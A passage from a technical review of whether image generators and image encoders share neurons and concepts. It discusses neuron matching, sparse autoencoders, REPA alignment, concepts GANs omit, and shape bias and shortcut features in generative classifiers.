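The derivation also relies on the assumption that features have the same order of importance in both networks because the networks learned from comparable data. This is plausible for two encoders but much less obvious for a generator and an encoder. The exact position of a chair leg matters a great deal when drawing the chair but may hardly matter when matching it with a caption. If the generator had a neuron for the leg and the encoder didn't, that neuron would have no match. The derivation therefore gives the number of neurons two networks should share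 if the same features are important to both, but it doesn't explain why networks with opposite tasks would meet that condition.

### GPT-5.4 as a judge of single neurons

The split between clean and crowded neurons is a better test of the model than the power law because it was a further prediction. Dravid and colleagues measured the split using GPT-5.4, which can interpret pictures. For each neuron, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures with the highest average activation, along with the neuron's maps, and asked whether a single visual feature, such as an object, stripes or glossy surfaces, explained the activity in all of them.

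At each model size, they tested five separate sets of 100 matched neurons and five sets of 100 unmatched ones. In OpenCLIP, the share that GPT-5.4 judged monosemantic rose with size among the matched neurons and fell among the unmatched ones. They found the same pattern in DINOv2 and the diffusion models.

The percentages themselves mean little because they depend on how many pictures GPT-5.4 receives. As the researchers increased the number from 2 to 50, fewer neurons passed, presumably because each new picture is another chance to find an exception. The gap between matched and unmatched neurons remained stable.

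The rate fell among unmatched neurons, which suggests that larger networks really do differ and that the rise among matched neurons isn't just a side effect of their shrinking share. If networks of every size had the same mix of clean and muddled neurons, and the search picked the cleanest, then picking the top 4% instead of the top 10% would make the matched group cleaner on average. But it would also leave more clean neurons in the unmatched group, so the rate there should rise too.

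The change of generator could also be a cause. GPT-5.4 judged each neuron on pictures from the generator in its own pair. Sana and Flux.2 might produce more varied pictures than pMF, which would reveal a second feature in neurons that seemed to respond to only one before. This could lower the rate among unmatched neurons in the largest encoders, but it can't explain the results for DINOv2, which was paired only with pMF models.

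The researchers also tested whether GPT-5.4 could work out what a neuron responds to. They showed it the 20 pictures that activated the neuron most, then ten new ones without maps. Five of the new pictures ranked next in activation, and five came from the half of the collection that activated the neuron least. Across five sets of 100 random OpenCLIP neurons, GPT-5.4 classified 79% of the new pictures correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, it found about 3.5 of the five activating pictures and wrongly chose one in nine of the others.

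GPT-5.4 evidently captures a good deal about these neurons, but predicting which pictures activate a neuron is a different task from deciding whether it has one feature or several. Comparing GPT-5.4's classifications with people's would test the second task more directly. Even people might disagree, since the answer depends on how finely they divide concepts. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if the feature is "mammals" and polysemantic if the two species count as separate features.

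The choice of pictures may also distort the results, because averaging over the whole map favours widespread activity. If a face neuron's value is 5 at one of 256 positions and 0 elsewhere, its average is about 0.02. A picture in which the same neuron's value is 0.1 everywhere would rank higher, although it may contain no face. The 20 pictures could therefore misrepresent neurons that respond to small objects.

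### Matched neurons that nobody has switched off

Dravid and colleagues compared activations in the vision models without ablating or inserting any matched neurons, so their results don't show that either network relies on them. A neuron can track a feature that the network often draws without it, as the window unit in the kitchen generator did.

One-step generators make the missing experiment fairly simple. A researcher could ablate a matched neuron, see what disappears from the picture, and repeat this with unmatched neurons from the same layer. The encoder would need a separate test, such as checking whether ablating the partner neuron makes it harder to tell pictures with the feature from pictures without it.

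Measuring a neuron's selectivity can't replace these tests. Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, say it is an open question whether class-selective units are necessary or sufficient for deep networks to work. A large encoder could have a more selective snout neuron than a small one but depend on it less, if many of its other neurons also carry information about snouts.

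### The DINOv3 exception

DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, doesn't follow the power law. When Dravid and colleagues matched DINOv3 encoders of increasing size with diffusion models, the number of matches did not rise steadily. DINOv3's training includes an extra constraint that pushes its intermediate representations to match statistics from earlier in training. The researchers suspect that this constraint changes how features line up with neurons, but they didn't test this.

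The capacity model doesn't predict this failure because it calculates the number of shared neurons from the network's size and the importance of its features, with no term for this kind of constraint. One of the four encoder families tested broke the pattern, so the power law is an unreliable guide to untested encoders.

Training the same encoder with and without the constraint would test their explanation directly, but it would take a lot of compute. A less compute-intensive test would use weighted mixtures of DINOv3's neurons to predict the activations of generator neurons that have no partner in DINOv3. If the predictions held up on new pictures, DINOv3 would contain much the same information as those generator neurons, but spread over many of its own.

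## Concepts shared as directions or whole layers instead of single neurons

Two networks can share concepts without having matching neurons, as DINOv3 may illustrate. Many neurons don't match even between two classifiers with the same task, so an unmatched neuron may have nothing to do with the difference between generating and recognising images.

### Classifiers that differ only in their random seed

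In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained one version of the AlexNet classifier four times on the same ImageNet photographs, changing only the random starting weights. The four networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

The researchers then correlated every unit in a layer of one network with every unit in the same layer of another. Some units had nearly perfect counterparts, but for others the best correlation was only about 0.3. Using mutual information instead of correlation gave similar matches.

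A unit without a counterpart might still correspond to a mixture of units. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one of the six will have no partner of its own, even if both groups carry the same information. To look for such cases, Li and colleagues trained a linear mapping to predict each unit in the second network from a weighted sum of the first network's units. They also tried penalizing the weights to push most of them to zero and see how few units were enough.

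| Layer | Units | Share with no match above 0.5 | Prediction error, no penalty | Prediction error, penalty of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.172 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.392 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.462 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.477 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 |

With the heaviest penalty, the errors in all five layers were between 0.47 and 0.52, so an error near 0.5 seems to mean that the mapping predicts almost nothing. By that standard, the predictions are good in conv1 and weak in conv2.

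The mappings needed few units in either layer. One for conv1 that used 4.7 units on average had an error of 0.235, and one for conv2 that used 2.5 units did nearly as well as one that could use all 256. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks learn common subspaces but divide them among their units differently, though the mappings support this only for the first two layers.

The poor results for the deeper layers may come from the fitting procedure. In conv4, a penalty of 0.0001 lowered the error from 0.478 to 0.423. A penalty can't improve the best possible fit, so the training without one probably hadn't found that fit. The deeper layers might have much more in common than one would conclude from these errors.

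In conv4, 92% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5 in another network with the same design, data and task. So if a diffusion model and an encoder share only a small fraction of their neurons, their opposite tasks may not be the main reason. The 92% figure isn't directly comparable with Dravid and colleagues' results, though, because they set no minimum correlation and searched across all layers.

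### Matching groups of units

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, developed a stricter test that compares groups of units. They list a unit's activations over many inputs as a vector z. The weighted sums of several such vectors form a subspace, or span. A group X in one network and a group Y in another form an *ε-approximate match* if

dist(z_x, span(Y)) ≤ ε|z_x| for every x in X, and dist(z_y, span(X)) ≤ ε|z_y| for every y in Y

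For each unit in X, some weighted sum of the units in Y must reproduce it with an error of at most ε times that unit's length, and vice versa. If ε is 0, the two groups have the same span, so the next layer could get the same information from either.

In the earlier example of two networks that store three colours in triangles rotated by different amounts, no single unit in one network matches a single unit in the other, but the first network's two units together exactly match the second's two.

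Wang and colleagues call a match *simple* if it isn't a union of smaller matches. Many simple matches with one unit on each side would mean the networks share neurons. If all the simple matches were large, the networks would share information without sharing neurons.

A union of matches is always a match, so there is one largest match. To find it, the researchers start with all the units in both layers and delete any unit that a mixture of the other network's remaining units can't reproduce. They repeat this until there are no more units to delete, then use the share of units left as their similarity score.

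Wang and colleagues applied the test to VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each experiment compared five networks with different seeds. Most convolutional layers had very low scores, and in deep networks the scores were almost zero. Layers near the input and output often scored higher, which they attribute to the networks receiving the same images and giving mostly the same correct answers. Even in these layers, they found very few small simple matches.

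This threshold is much stricter than the one behind the 2015 result that 83% of conv1 units had a match above 0.5, so the two results need not conflict. If two units correlate at r, the best linear prediction of one from the other leaves an error of √(1 − r²) times the length of the predicted unit's activation vector, after subtracting its mean. A correlation of 0.5 therefore leaves an error of 0.87. To pass with ε = 0.5, a pair would need a correlation of 0.87.

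The score can also change abruptly with ε. If mixtures of one network's units could reproduce 80% of the squared length of every unit in the other, the error would be √0.2, or about 0.45, of each unit's length. The similarity would be 0 at ε = 0.4 and 1 at ε = 0.5. Two networks can therefore overlap a great deal and still score near zero. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the networks learn different representations or whether subspace matching is a poor way to compare them.

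### One dictionary code for several encoders

Even if two networks share a subspace, the subspace alone doesn't tell us which directions in it represent concepts. Sparse autoencoders are a way to look for such directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, where each entry is a direction in the layer. A common version computes

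Z = TopK(W(A − b)) and Â = ZD

A is the list of activations, Z is the code and D is the dictionary. TopK keeps the K largest values in the code and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W, b and D to bring the reconstruction Â close to A.

In the colour example, a dictionary could have the entries (1, 0) for red, (−½, √3/2) for green and (−½, −√3/2) for blue. The activation (½, √3/2) would then be one part red plus one part green, although neither unit represents a single colour. The second network would need different entries because its triangle is turned, but the code "one red, one green, no blue" could be the same in both networks.

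In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) train one sparse code shared by several models. Each model has its own encoder, which turns activations into the code, and its own dictionary, which turns the code back into activations. An entry in the code corresponds to a different direction in each model but is meant to represent the same concept in all of them.

At each training step, the researchers choose one model i at random and encode its activations for a batch of images. They then decode the result into the activations of every model j and add up the errors:

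L = Σ ‖A_j − E_i(A_i)D_j‖, summed over all models j

Training updates only the chosen model's encoder and dictionary, so the encoder has to produce codes that the other models' dictionaries can also use to reconstruct activations.

The three models are DINOv2, SigLIP (an encoder trained with captions) and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet. None of them is generative, so these results are evidence only about recognition models, although the method could include a generator in the same code.

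The activations come from the models' final layers, and the shared code has 6,144 entries, eight times the width of those layers. Thasarathan and colleagues measure reconstruction by R², the share of the activations' variance that the code explains. On ImageNet, they report 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for the classifier. Separate sparse autoencoders reach about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, so sharing the code makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate. The values are somewhat lower on collections of textures and celebrity faces, but at least 0.45, which suggests that the dictionaries are useful beyond ImageNet.

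Encoding one model's activations and decoding them into another's also gave positive R² values. This shows only that the reconstructions were more accurate than predicting the average activation.

### Scoring how widely models share a concept

The researchers use two measures of universality. *Firing entropy* measures how evenly a concept's activity is spread over the models. A concept "fires" when its value in the code exceeds a threshold. If p_i is the share of all its firings that come from model i, then for M models

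firing entropy = −(1/log M) Σ p_i log p_i

With three models, a concept scores 1 if it fires equally often in all of them, log 2/log 3 (about 0.63) if it fires equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it fires in only one. The scores peaked near 1, with more than 1,000 of the 6,144 concepts at that peak, and again at about 0.6, which would fit concepts that mostly belong to two of the three models.

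A high firing entropy doesn't mean that the models agree about any particular image. A concept could fire on 100 patches in each model and score 1 even if no patch appeared in more than one of the lists. The *co-fire proportion* addresses this:

co-fire proportion for model i = patches on which the concept fires in every model / patches on which it fires in model i

The 100 or so most important concepts fired in all three models at once 50–80% of the time, and this proportion fell gradually for less important concepts. It averaged 34.4% for SigLIP, 32.6% for the classifier and 26.6% for DINOv2. So when a concept fired in one model, it usually didn't fire in at least one of the others, even though training had forced the models to share a code.

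Importance here means *energy*, the squared length of a concept's average contribution to the reconstruction. Energy correlated with the number of co-firings at 0.63 across all concepts, and at 0.89 among concepts with at least 1,000 co-firings. Thasarathan and colleagues infer that the most important concepts are also the most universal. Part of this correlation is probably automatic, because a concept that fires more often has more chances to fire in all three models and also has a higher average contribution. A more convincing test would compare energy with the co-fire proportion among concepts that fire equally often.

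Joint training might also create correspondences that the separate models don't clearly have. To check, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model alone and paired its dictionary entries with the universal ones. They counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity exceeded 0.5. For the classifier, 38% of concepts matched, compared with 26% for DINOv2, 23% for SigLIP and none for random dictionaries.

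Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training finds shared concepts that separate training misses. But training a dictionary to reconstruct other models' activations rewards directions that are easy to predict across models, whether or not they are the most natural description of any one model. Two sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model may also learn different directions, and measuring that difference would show how much joint training adds.

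Some concepts appeared in only one model. DINOv2 had its own entries for lines converging towards a vanishing point and for tilted scenes. SigLIP had an entry that responded to both star shapes and the written word "star", which makes sense for a model trained with captions. Even a shared entry may not represent exactly the same thing in every model. For some models, images optimised to activate a shared entry for brown grass also contained birds.

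### Sparse dictionaries for diffusion models

A diffusion model is harder to fit into a common dictionary because its activations change from one denoising step to the next. Its layers also have different activation patterns, so researchers first trained a separate dictionary for each position in the network. These dictionaries are not aligned, so entry 500 in one has no relation to entry 500 in another.

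*SharedSAE* (2026) is the most comprehensive attempt to solve this problem within one diffusion model. It uses a single dictionary for several blocks and for the whole denoising process. Among the earlier methods it discusses, SAeUron trained one dictionary on a block's activations from many denoising steps, and TIDE also adjusted the autoencoder's input according to the step. With these methods, researchers can follow one feature as an image is generated, but they can't connect it to a feature in an image encoder.

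Researchers often use recognition models to help name a generator's features. *D-Scope* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to diffusion transformers, describes related work that uses object detection and segmentation to associate diffusion features with objects. Like GAN dissection, this method compares the generator's features with a recognition model's output, not its internal features.

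Training one dictionary on both a diffusion model and an encoder would be a more direct test, and one-step generators would make it easier. The test would need a null control, such as training the same dictionary with the encoder's activations assigned to the wrong images. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that a sparse autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct activations, so the reconstruction loss determines what its dictionary represents. Good reconstruction alone wouldn't show that either network uses the shared entries as concepts.

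### Training a generator to agree with an encoder

Researchers have connected diffusion models and encoders more directly by comparing whole layers. In *Representation Alignment for Generation*, Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024) measured how similar a diffusion transformer's layers already were to those of DINOv2, then trained new transformers to be more similar, using a method they call REPA.

Most of their experiments use SiT, a flow-matching transformer that generates compressed versions of ImageNet pictures. They first tested its features with *linear probing*, which trains a linear classifier on a frozen network's activations. In the largest SiT, the features were most useful for classification at layer 20 of 28, but still much less useful than DINOv2's. SiT's features quickly became less useful after layer 20, presumably because the last layers have to produce fine detail.

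To compare the layers themselves, Yu and colleagues used CKNNA, a measure from the 2024 paper that proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large models are converging on a common representation of the world. CKNNA asks whether two networks treat the same images as similar. Let K_ij be the similarity of images i and j in the first network (the inner product of their activations, after centring), and L_ij their similarity in the second. Then

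CKNNA = Σ a_ij K_ij L_ij / √(Σ k_ij K_ij² · Σ l_ij L_ij²)

Here k_ij is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i in the first network, and 0 otherwise. l_ij is defined the same way for the second network, and a_ij is 1 only if j is a neighbour of i in both. If the two networks agree on how similar each pair of images is, the score is 1.

An ordinary SiT agreed with DINOv2 more than a masked autoencoder did, but less than another self-supervised encoder, MoCo v3, did. The agreement rose slowly with model size and training time. This fits the finding of Dravid and colleagues that larger diffusion models and encoders have more matching neurons, but the agreement here doesn't depend on single neurons.

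REPA adds a second loss to SiT's training. DINOv2 processes the clean image and produces a vector y_n for each patch n, while SiT processes a noisy version and produces a vector h_n in one of its early layers. A small trainable network P, called the projection, converts h_n into a prediction of y_n:

L_REPA = −(1/N) Σ sim(y_n, P(h_n)), summed over the N patches

The function sim measures similarity, usually as the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The full loss is SiT's usual loss plus λ times L_REPA, with λ typically 0.5. DINOv2 and the projection are needed only during training.

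The table gives Fréchet Inception Distances for the largest SiT, with 675 million parameters. Lower is better.

| Training | Steps | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 400,000 | 17.2 |
| Ordinary | 7 million | 8.3 |
| REPA | 400,000 | 7.9 |
| REPA | 4 million | 5.9 |

REPA did slightly better after 400,000 steps than ordinary training did after 7 million, a speed-up of at least 17.5 times in steps. That figure leaves out the computation used to train DINOv2. The advantage is also smaller at the end of training if both models use guidance, a sampling method that pushes images more strongly towards the requested category. With standard guidance, REPA lowered the final distance from 2.06 to 1.80.

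Different layers were best for making images and for recognising them. In a SiT with 24 layers, applying the loss at layer 8 gave a distance of 10.0, and linear probing of that layer gave 68.1% accuracy. Moving the loss to layer 16 raised the accuracy to 71.1% but worsened the distance to 12.1. Yu and colleagues suggest that early alignment leaves the remaining layers free to work on detail. If so, a generator benefits from features like an encoder's partway through the network but needs to move away from them in later layers.

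### Which property of the encoder helps

Yu and colleagues compared several encoders and found that those with better features for classification generally produced better generators. This would support the view that generators need to learn the same object categories as classifiers, but a larger comparison points to a different conclusion.

Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What matters for Representation Alignment*, used 27 encoders as targets for REPA. An encoder's ImageNet accuracy correlated with the generator's Fréchet Inception Distance at only 0.26, ignoring the sign. Four measures of spatial structure correlated with it at about 0.85 to 0.89. The simplest of these is

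spatial structure = average similarity of nearby patches − average similarity of distant patches

If nearby patches have an average cosine similarity of 0.7 and distant ones 0.3, the score is 0.4. A high score means the encoder distinguishes between different parts of an image, which is useful for finding the boundaries between objects.

Using PE-Core-G, a large encoder with an ImageNet accuracy of 82.8%, as the target gave a distance of 32.3 (lower is better). A much smaller encoder, derived from PE-Core-G and tuned for spatial tasks, gave a distance of about 21, although its accuracy was 53.1%. SAM2-S also gave a lower distance than PE-Core-G, with an accuracy of only about 24%.

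Encoders differ in many ways besides spatial structure, so Singh and colleagues also altered a single encoder. DINOv2 produces one vector that summarises the whole image, and they added increasing amounts of it to every patch. Linear probing accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, but the generator's distance worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. Adding the same vector everywhere makes the patches more alike, and the loss of spatial contrast apparently hurt generation more than the extra category information helped.

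Even SIFT and HOG, two hand-designed image descriptors, improved the generators somewhat. They summarise local edges and have no learned concepts of trees or faces, so at least part of REPA's benefit doesn't require sharing such concepts.

Singh and colleagues used these findings to modify REPA. They replaced the projection with a convolution, which preserves more of the spatial layout, and subtracted much of the patches' average from each patch. This version, iREPA, learned faster than REPA across a range of encoders and model sizes.

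Removing the average can help because the part all patches share can dominate cosine similarity, the measure REPA uses. Suppose each patch's vector is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. A prediction containing only the shared part has a nearly perfect similarity of 3/√10, or about 0.95, with every patch, but carries no information about how the patches differ.

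*Beyond Point-Wise Matching* (2026) raises a related objection, arguing that comparing patches one at a time fails to capture the spatial structure of the encoder's features. It proposes aligning that structure directly. The objection matters because real predictions are imperfect; a generator that reproduced every patch's vector perfectly would also reproduce the relations between them.

### Closer agreement without matching neurons

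Correlations between two finished networks can't show whether the features they share help to generate images. REPA trains a generator to predict an encoder's features, and the generator's images improve much sooner. This is good causal evidence that learning to predict those features helps a network learn to generate. Showing that a finished generator depends on them would still take an ablation.

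REPA also doesn't show that the two networks share units. The projection can combine all the coordinates of SiT's layer, so the loss doesn't depend on which coordinate holds which information. If we rotated the layer and built the reverse rotation into the projection, L_REPA would stay the same. REPA also compares the outputs of whole transformer blocks, not the MLP neurons that Dravid and colleagues matched.

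CKNNA has the same limitation, because rotating a layer leaves the inner products between images unchanged. An AlexNet layer and its rotated copy would have a CKNNA of 1, even though the rotation removed most of the layer's unique concept detectors.

Using recognition networks in training also makes any matches found later harder to interpret. If a generator trained with REPA had many neurons in common with DINOv2, the extra loss might have caused the overlap. The pMF generators have a milder version of this problem, since their training also used a recognition network.

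To test how agreement between layers relates to agreement between neurons, researchers could train the same SiT with and without REPA and search both versions for neurons that match DINOv2's. Since SiT takes a noisy image as input, all the networks could process the same photographs, with a fixed amount of noise added for SiT. If CKNNA rose but the number of matches stayed the same, the networks would share more information without sharing more neurons. If the number of matches also rose, something other than the REPA loss would have to explain why the shared information lined up with single neurons.

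## What generators and classifiers do not share

A neuron without a match is weak evidence that a generator and an encoder differ. Two other comparisons are more informative. Some generators never draw objects that recognition models detect easily, and generators used as classifiers make different decisions from ordinary classifiers.

### Objects that GANs leave out

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) compared the objects in generated pictures with those in the training photographs. They ran the segmentation network from *GAN Dissection* on 10,000 images of each kind and averaged the area that each object class covered. The table lists classes that covered less area in the generated pictures than in the photographs.

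| Generator | Training photographs | Underrepresented classes |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | Churches | People, cars, fences |
| Progressive GAN | Bedrooms | People, cushions, carpets, lamps, several kinds of furniture |
| Progressive GAN | Kitchens | Chairs, stove exhausts |
| Progressive GAN | Living rooms | Coffee tables, ottomans |
| WGAN-GP, an older design | Bedrooms | Beds, curtains, cushions |
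| StyleGAN, a newer design | Bedrooms | Doors, wardrobes, people |

To summarise the differences in one number, they defined the Fréchet Segmentation Distance:

FSD = |μ_g − μ_t|² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½)

Here μ_g and μ_t list the average pixel count of each class in the generated and training images, and Σ_g and Σ_t describe how those counts vary together. The distance for bedrooms was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for the Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedroom photographs were 5.57 apart, so even StyleGAN's distance is about four times what sampling error would produce.

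Rarity doesn't fully explain the omissions. The church generator leaves out people, although they are more common in its training photographs than some classes it does generate, such as fountains.

The segmentation network might simply fail to recognise badly drawn people. To check, Bau and colleagues tried to make the generator reproduce real photographs that contained the missing objects. Searching for the right random input z didn't work well in a generator with 15 layers, so they solved an easier problem:

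1. A second network, trained to run the generator backwards, estimates z from the photograph.
2. The generator's early layers turn this estimate into activations at an intermediate layer.
3. Gradient descent adjusts those activations until the remaining layers produce a picture as close to the photograph as possible, with a penalty on large adjustments.

Given suitable activations, the later layers can make any picture that the whole generator can make. So if the later layers can't draw a person, neither can the whole generator. The method recovered the generator's own pictures almost perfectly, so a large difference between a real photograph and its reconstruction probably isn't a failure of the search.

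In the reconstructed church photographs, the generator left out large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence. It drew the scene as if they had never been there, rather than drawing them badly. When given a dining table with a white tablecloth, the bedroom generator produced something like a bed with a white sheet.

The penalty in step 3 keeps the search near the first estimate, which comes from a network trained on generated pictures, so activations further away might still produce a person. But the reconstructions and the area counts point to the same missing classes.

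A recognition model can have a concept that a generator trained on similar photographs lacks. The segmentation network finds people in the church photographs, but the generator trained on those photographs draws hardly any. A unit for people in the segmentation network would therefore have almost nothing to match in the generator's pictures.

Generators can learn some of these concepts. The conference room generator, for example, has units for people's heads and bodies. Training also makes a difference. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) reports that a modified GAN reconstructed real photographs of places more accurately than a standard one, with an average perceptual distance (LPIPS) of 0.433 instead of 0.528. A GAN generator can leave people out if its discriminator doesn't penalise this enough. A diffusion model's loss includes an error for every training photograph,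 so ignoring the people in them directly increases the loss.

### Choosing a label by denoising error

Diffusion models can classify photographs too, which allows a comparison with ordinary classifiers on the same task. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used two text-to-image diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, as follows:

1. Add random noise to the photograph.
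2. For each possible label, have the model remove the noise, guided by a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog".
3. Measure the squared difference between each result and the original photograph.
4. Repeat this with different amounts of noise, average the errors and choose the label with the lowest average.

As a formula, the chosen label is

argmin over y of E[w_t |x − x̃(x_t, y, t)|²]

where x is the photograph, x_t is its noisy version, x̃ is the model's reconstruction and w_t sets how much each noise level t counts. If the average error is 0.30 with "dog" and 0.34 with "clock", the answer is "dog". The error approximates −log p(x|y), apart from the weighting, so by Bayes' rule the label with the lowest error is the most probable one if all labels are equally common.

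Jaini and colleagues also tested Parti, an autoregressive model that generates an image as a sequence of tokens and computes the probability of the whole sequence directly. They compared the three generators with 52 discriminative models, several larger networks and 90 people on 17 sets of unusual images, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs.

One set tests whether a model relies on shape or texture. It comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), in which Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, for instance a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. A model's shape bias is

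shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that match neither the shape nor the texture don't count. People's shape bias averages 96%.

The researchers also measured error consistency, which shows whether a model and a person tend to fail on the same images:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

"Agreement" means that both are right or both are wrong. If each is right on 90% of the images, they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5.

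| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on unusual images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 1 prompt | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, classifier with 22 billion parameters | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ViT-L classifier | 42% | 73% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 classifier | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

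All three generators have a higher shape bias than any of the discriminative models. Error consistency separates the two kinds of model less clearly. Imagen scores highest, but Stable Diffusion is slightly behind CLIP with 80 prompts, and Parti is behind CLIP with either set of prompts. But on the images with conflicting shape and texture, the generators make errors similar to people's, while the discriminative models' errors mostly resemble each other's.

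The two CLIP rows use the same image encoder, so the units and their activations for each picture are identical. Only the text prompts that represent the labels differ, yet the shape bias is 80% in one row and 57% in the other. Two models could likewise have identical units for outlines and textures but give different answers because they weight those units differently.

### Where the shape bias comes from

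The generators' shape bias might come from learning to generate, from the training data or from the noise added during training. Jaini and colleagues tested the noise explanation by training a ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier, on ImageNet photographs with diffusion-style noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and adding noise to the test images as well raised it to 78%. Noise hides fine texture more than large outlines, so training on noisy pictures should make a network rely more on shape.

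This classifier never learned to generate anything, so noise alone can account for much of the difference between a ResNet-50 and a diffusion model. But noise didn't make the classifier resemble people in other ways. With noise in both training and testing, accuracy on the unusual images fell from 56% to 43% and error consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.18.

Parti was trained to generate images without diffusion noise and still had a shape bias of 92%, so noise can't be the only cause of a high shape bias. Parti also differs from ResNet-50 in its training data and its use of a language model. CLIP, which doesn't generate images, reached 80% with one prompt, which suggests that training on captioned pictures may contribute. Low resolution may also contribute, since Imagen received images of only 64 by 64 pixels, which removes much of the texture. However, Stable Diffusion had a shape bias of 93%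 at 512 by 512.

Work on discriminative networks also suggests that the training objective has a limited role. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, 2019) reports that changing the objective or the architecture had small effects on texture bias, while changes to the training images, such as noise, blur and less aggressive cropping, had much larger effects. The comparison covered supervised and unsupervised objectives, but isolating the effect of learning to generate would require training a generator and a classifier on the same images with the same noise.

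The test has problems. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. On average, classifiers recognised the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21% when they could choose among all their labels, but 20% and 30% when they could choose only from a short list. The shape bias calculated from these averages would be 16% with all labels and 40% with the short list, for the same networks and pictures.

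Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that texture has an advantage in the conflict images because it covers the background as well as the object. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting the images into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces. People kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled images. By this measure, the classifier depends mainly on small-scale shape rather than texture.

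The gap between 21% and 99% is so large that it probably reflects a real difference in how the models decide. But we can't tell from the ratio whether Imagen uses shape more than ResNet-50 does or only uses texture less. A high shape bias also doesn't guarantee robustness. In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024), networks with more shape bias were usually more robust to changes of style but less robust to noise.

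### Shortcut features

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. If nearly all the water birds in a collection appear over water, a discriminative classifier can learn to recognise the water instead of the bird. Once it gets most examples right this way, its loss is close to zero, so further training teaches it little about birds. A generative classifier has to model the whole image for each label, which includes the bird as well as the water.

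In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested this idea on five datasets where such features fail. They trained every model from scratch, so none benefited from extra data. The table gives accuracy on the groups or settings where the shortcut misleads. The third column gives the best result among a standard classifier and three methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

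| Task | Standard classifier | Best discriminative method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| Blond hair or not | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images from later years | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments (text) | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier was best on all five, by margins of half a point to more than 46 points. On toxic comments, however, it was about 11 points less accurate than the standard classifier on ordinary test examples.

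Generative training does not seem to help simply by teaching a network better features. Li and colleagues tested this on the comments with three models of identical design, measuring accuracy on the group where the shortcut fails. The first model learned only to predict the label and reached 35.7%. The second learned to predict the comment word by word and then the label, and reached 35.4%. The third, the generative classifier, started from the label and predicted the comment, and reached 61.4%.

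The second model had to learn about the whole comment, but it still relied on the shortcut to choose the label. So learning to generate helped only when the model also used its generative probabilities to choose the label. The experiment covered one collection of text, and nobody has repeated it with the image generators from the matching studies. If the result holds for images, a classifier could share many units with a generator and still rely on shortcuts that the generator avoids when it is used as a classifier.

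Li and colleagues used synthetic data to separate the features from their weights, giving two simple methods the same inputs. The label y is +1 or −1. A core feature equals y plus noise with standard deviation σ = 0.15, a shortcut feature equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise (after rescaling), and 1,024 further features are pure noise. Logistic regression learns p(y|x) directly. Linear discriminant analysis, a generative method, fits a normal distribution to each class and applies Bayes' rule.

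With enough data, the generative method weights each of these features by

weight = difference between the class averages / variance within a class

The core feature's weight is 2/0.0225, or about 89. The shortcut's class averages are 0.8 and −0.8 and its variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so its weight is 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4, a twentieth of the core feature's. In the experiments, the generative method nearly ignored the shortcut after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do the same.

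The advantage depends on the core feature being reliable. If σ is 0.6, the core feature's weight falls to 2/0.36, or about 5.6, barely more than the shortcut's. At this setting, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and misleading examples.

### When the training data are the same

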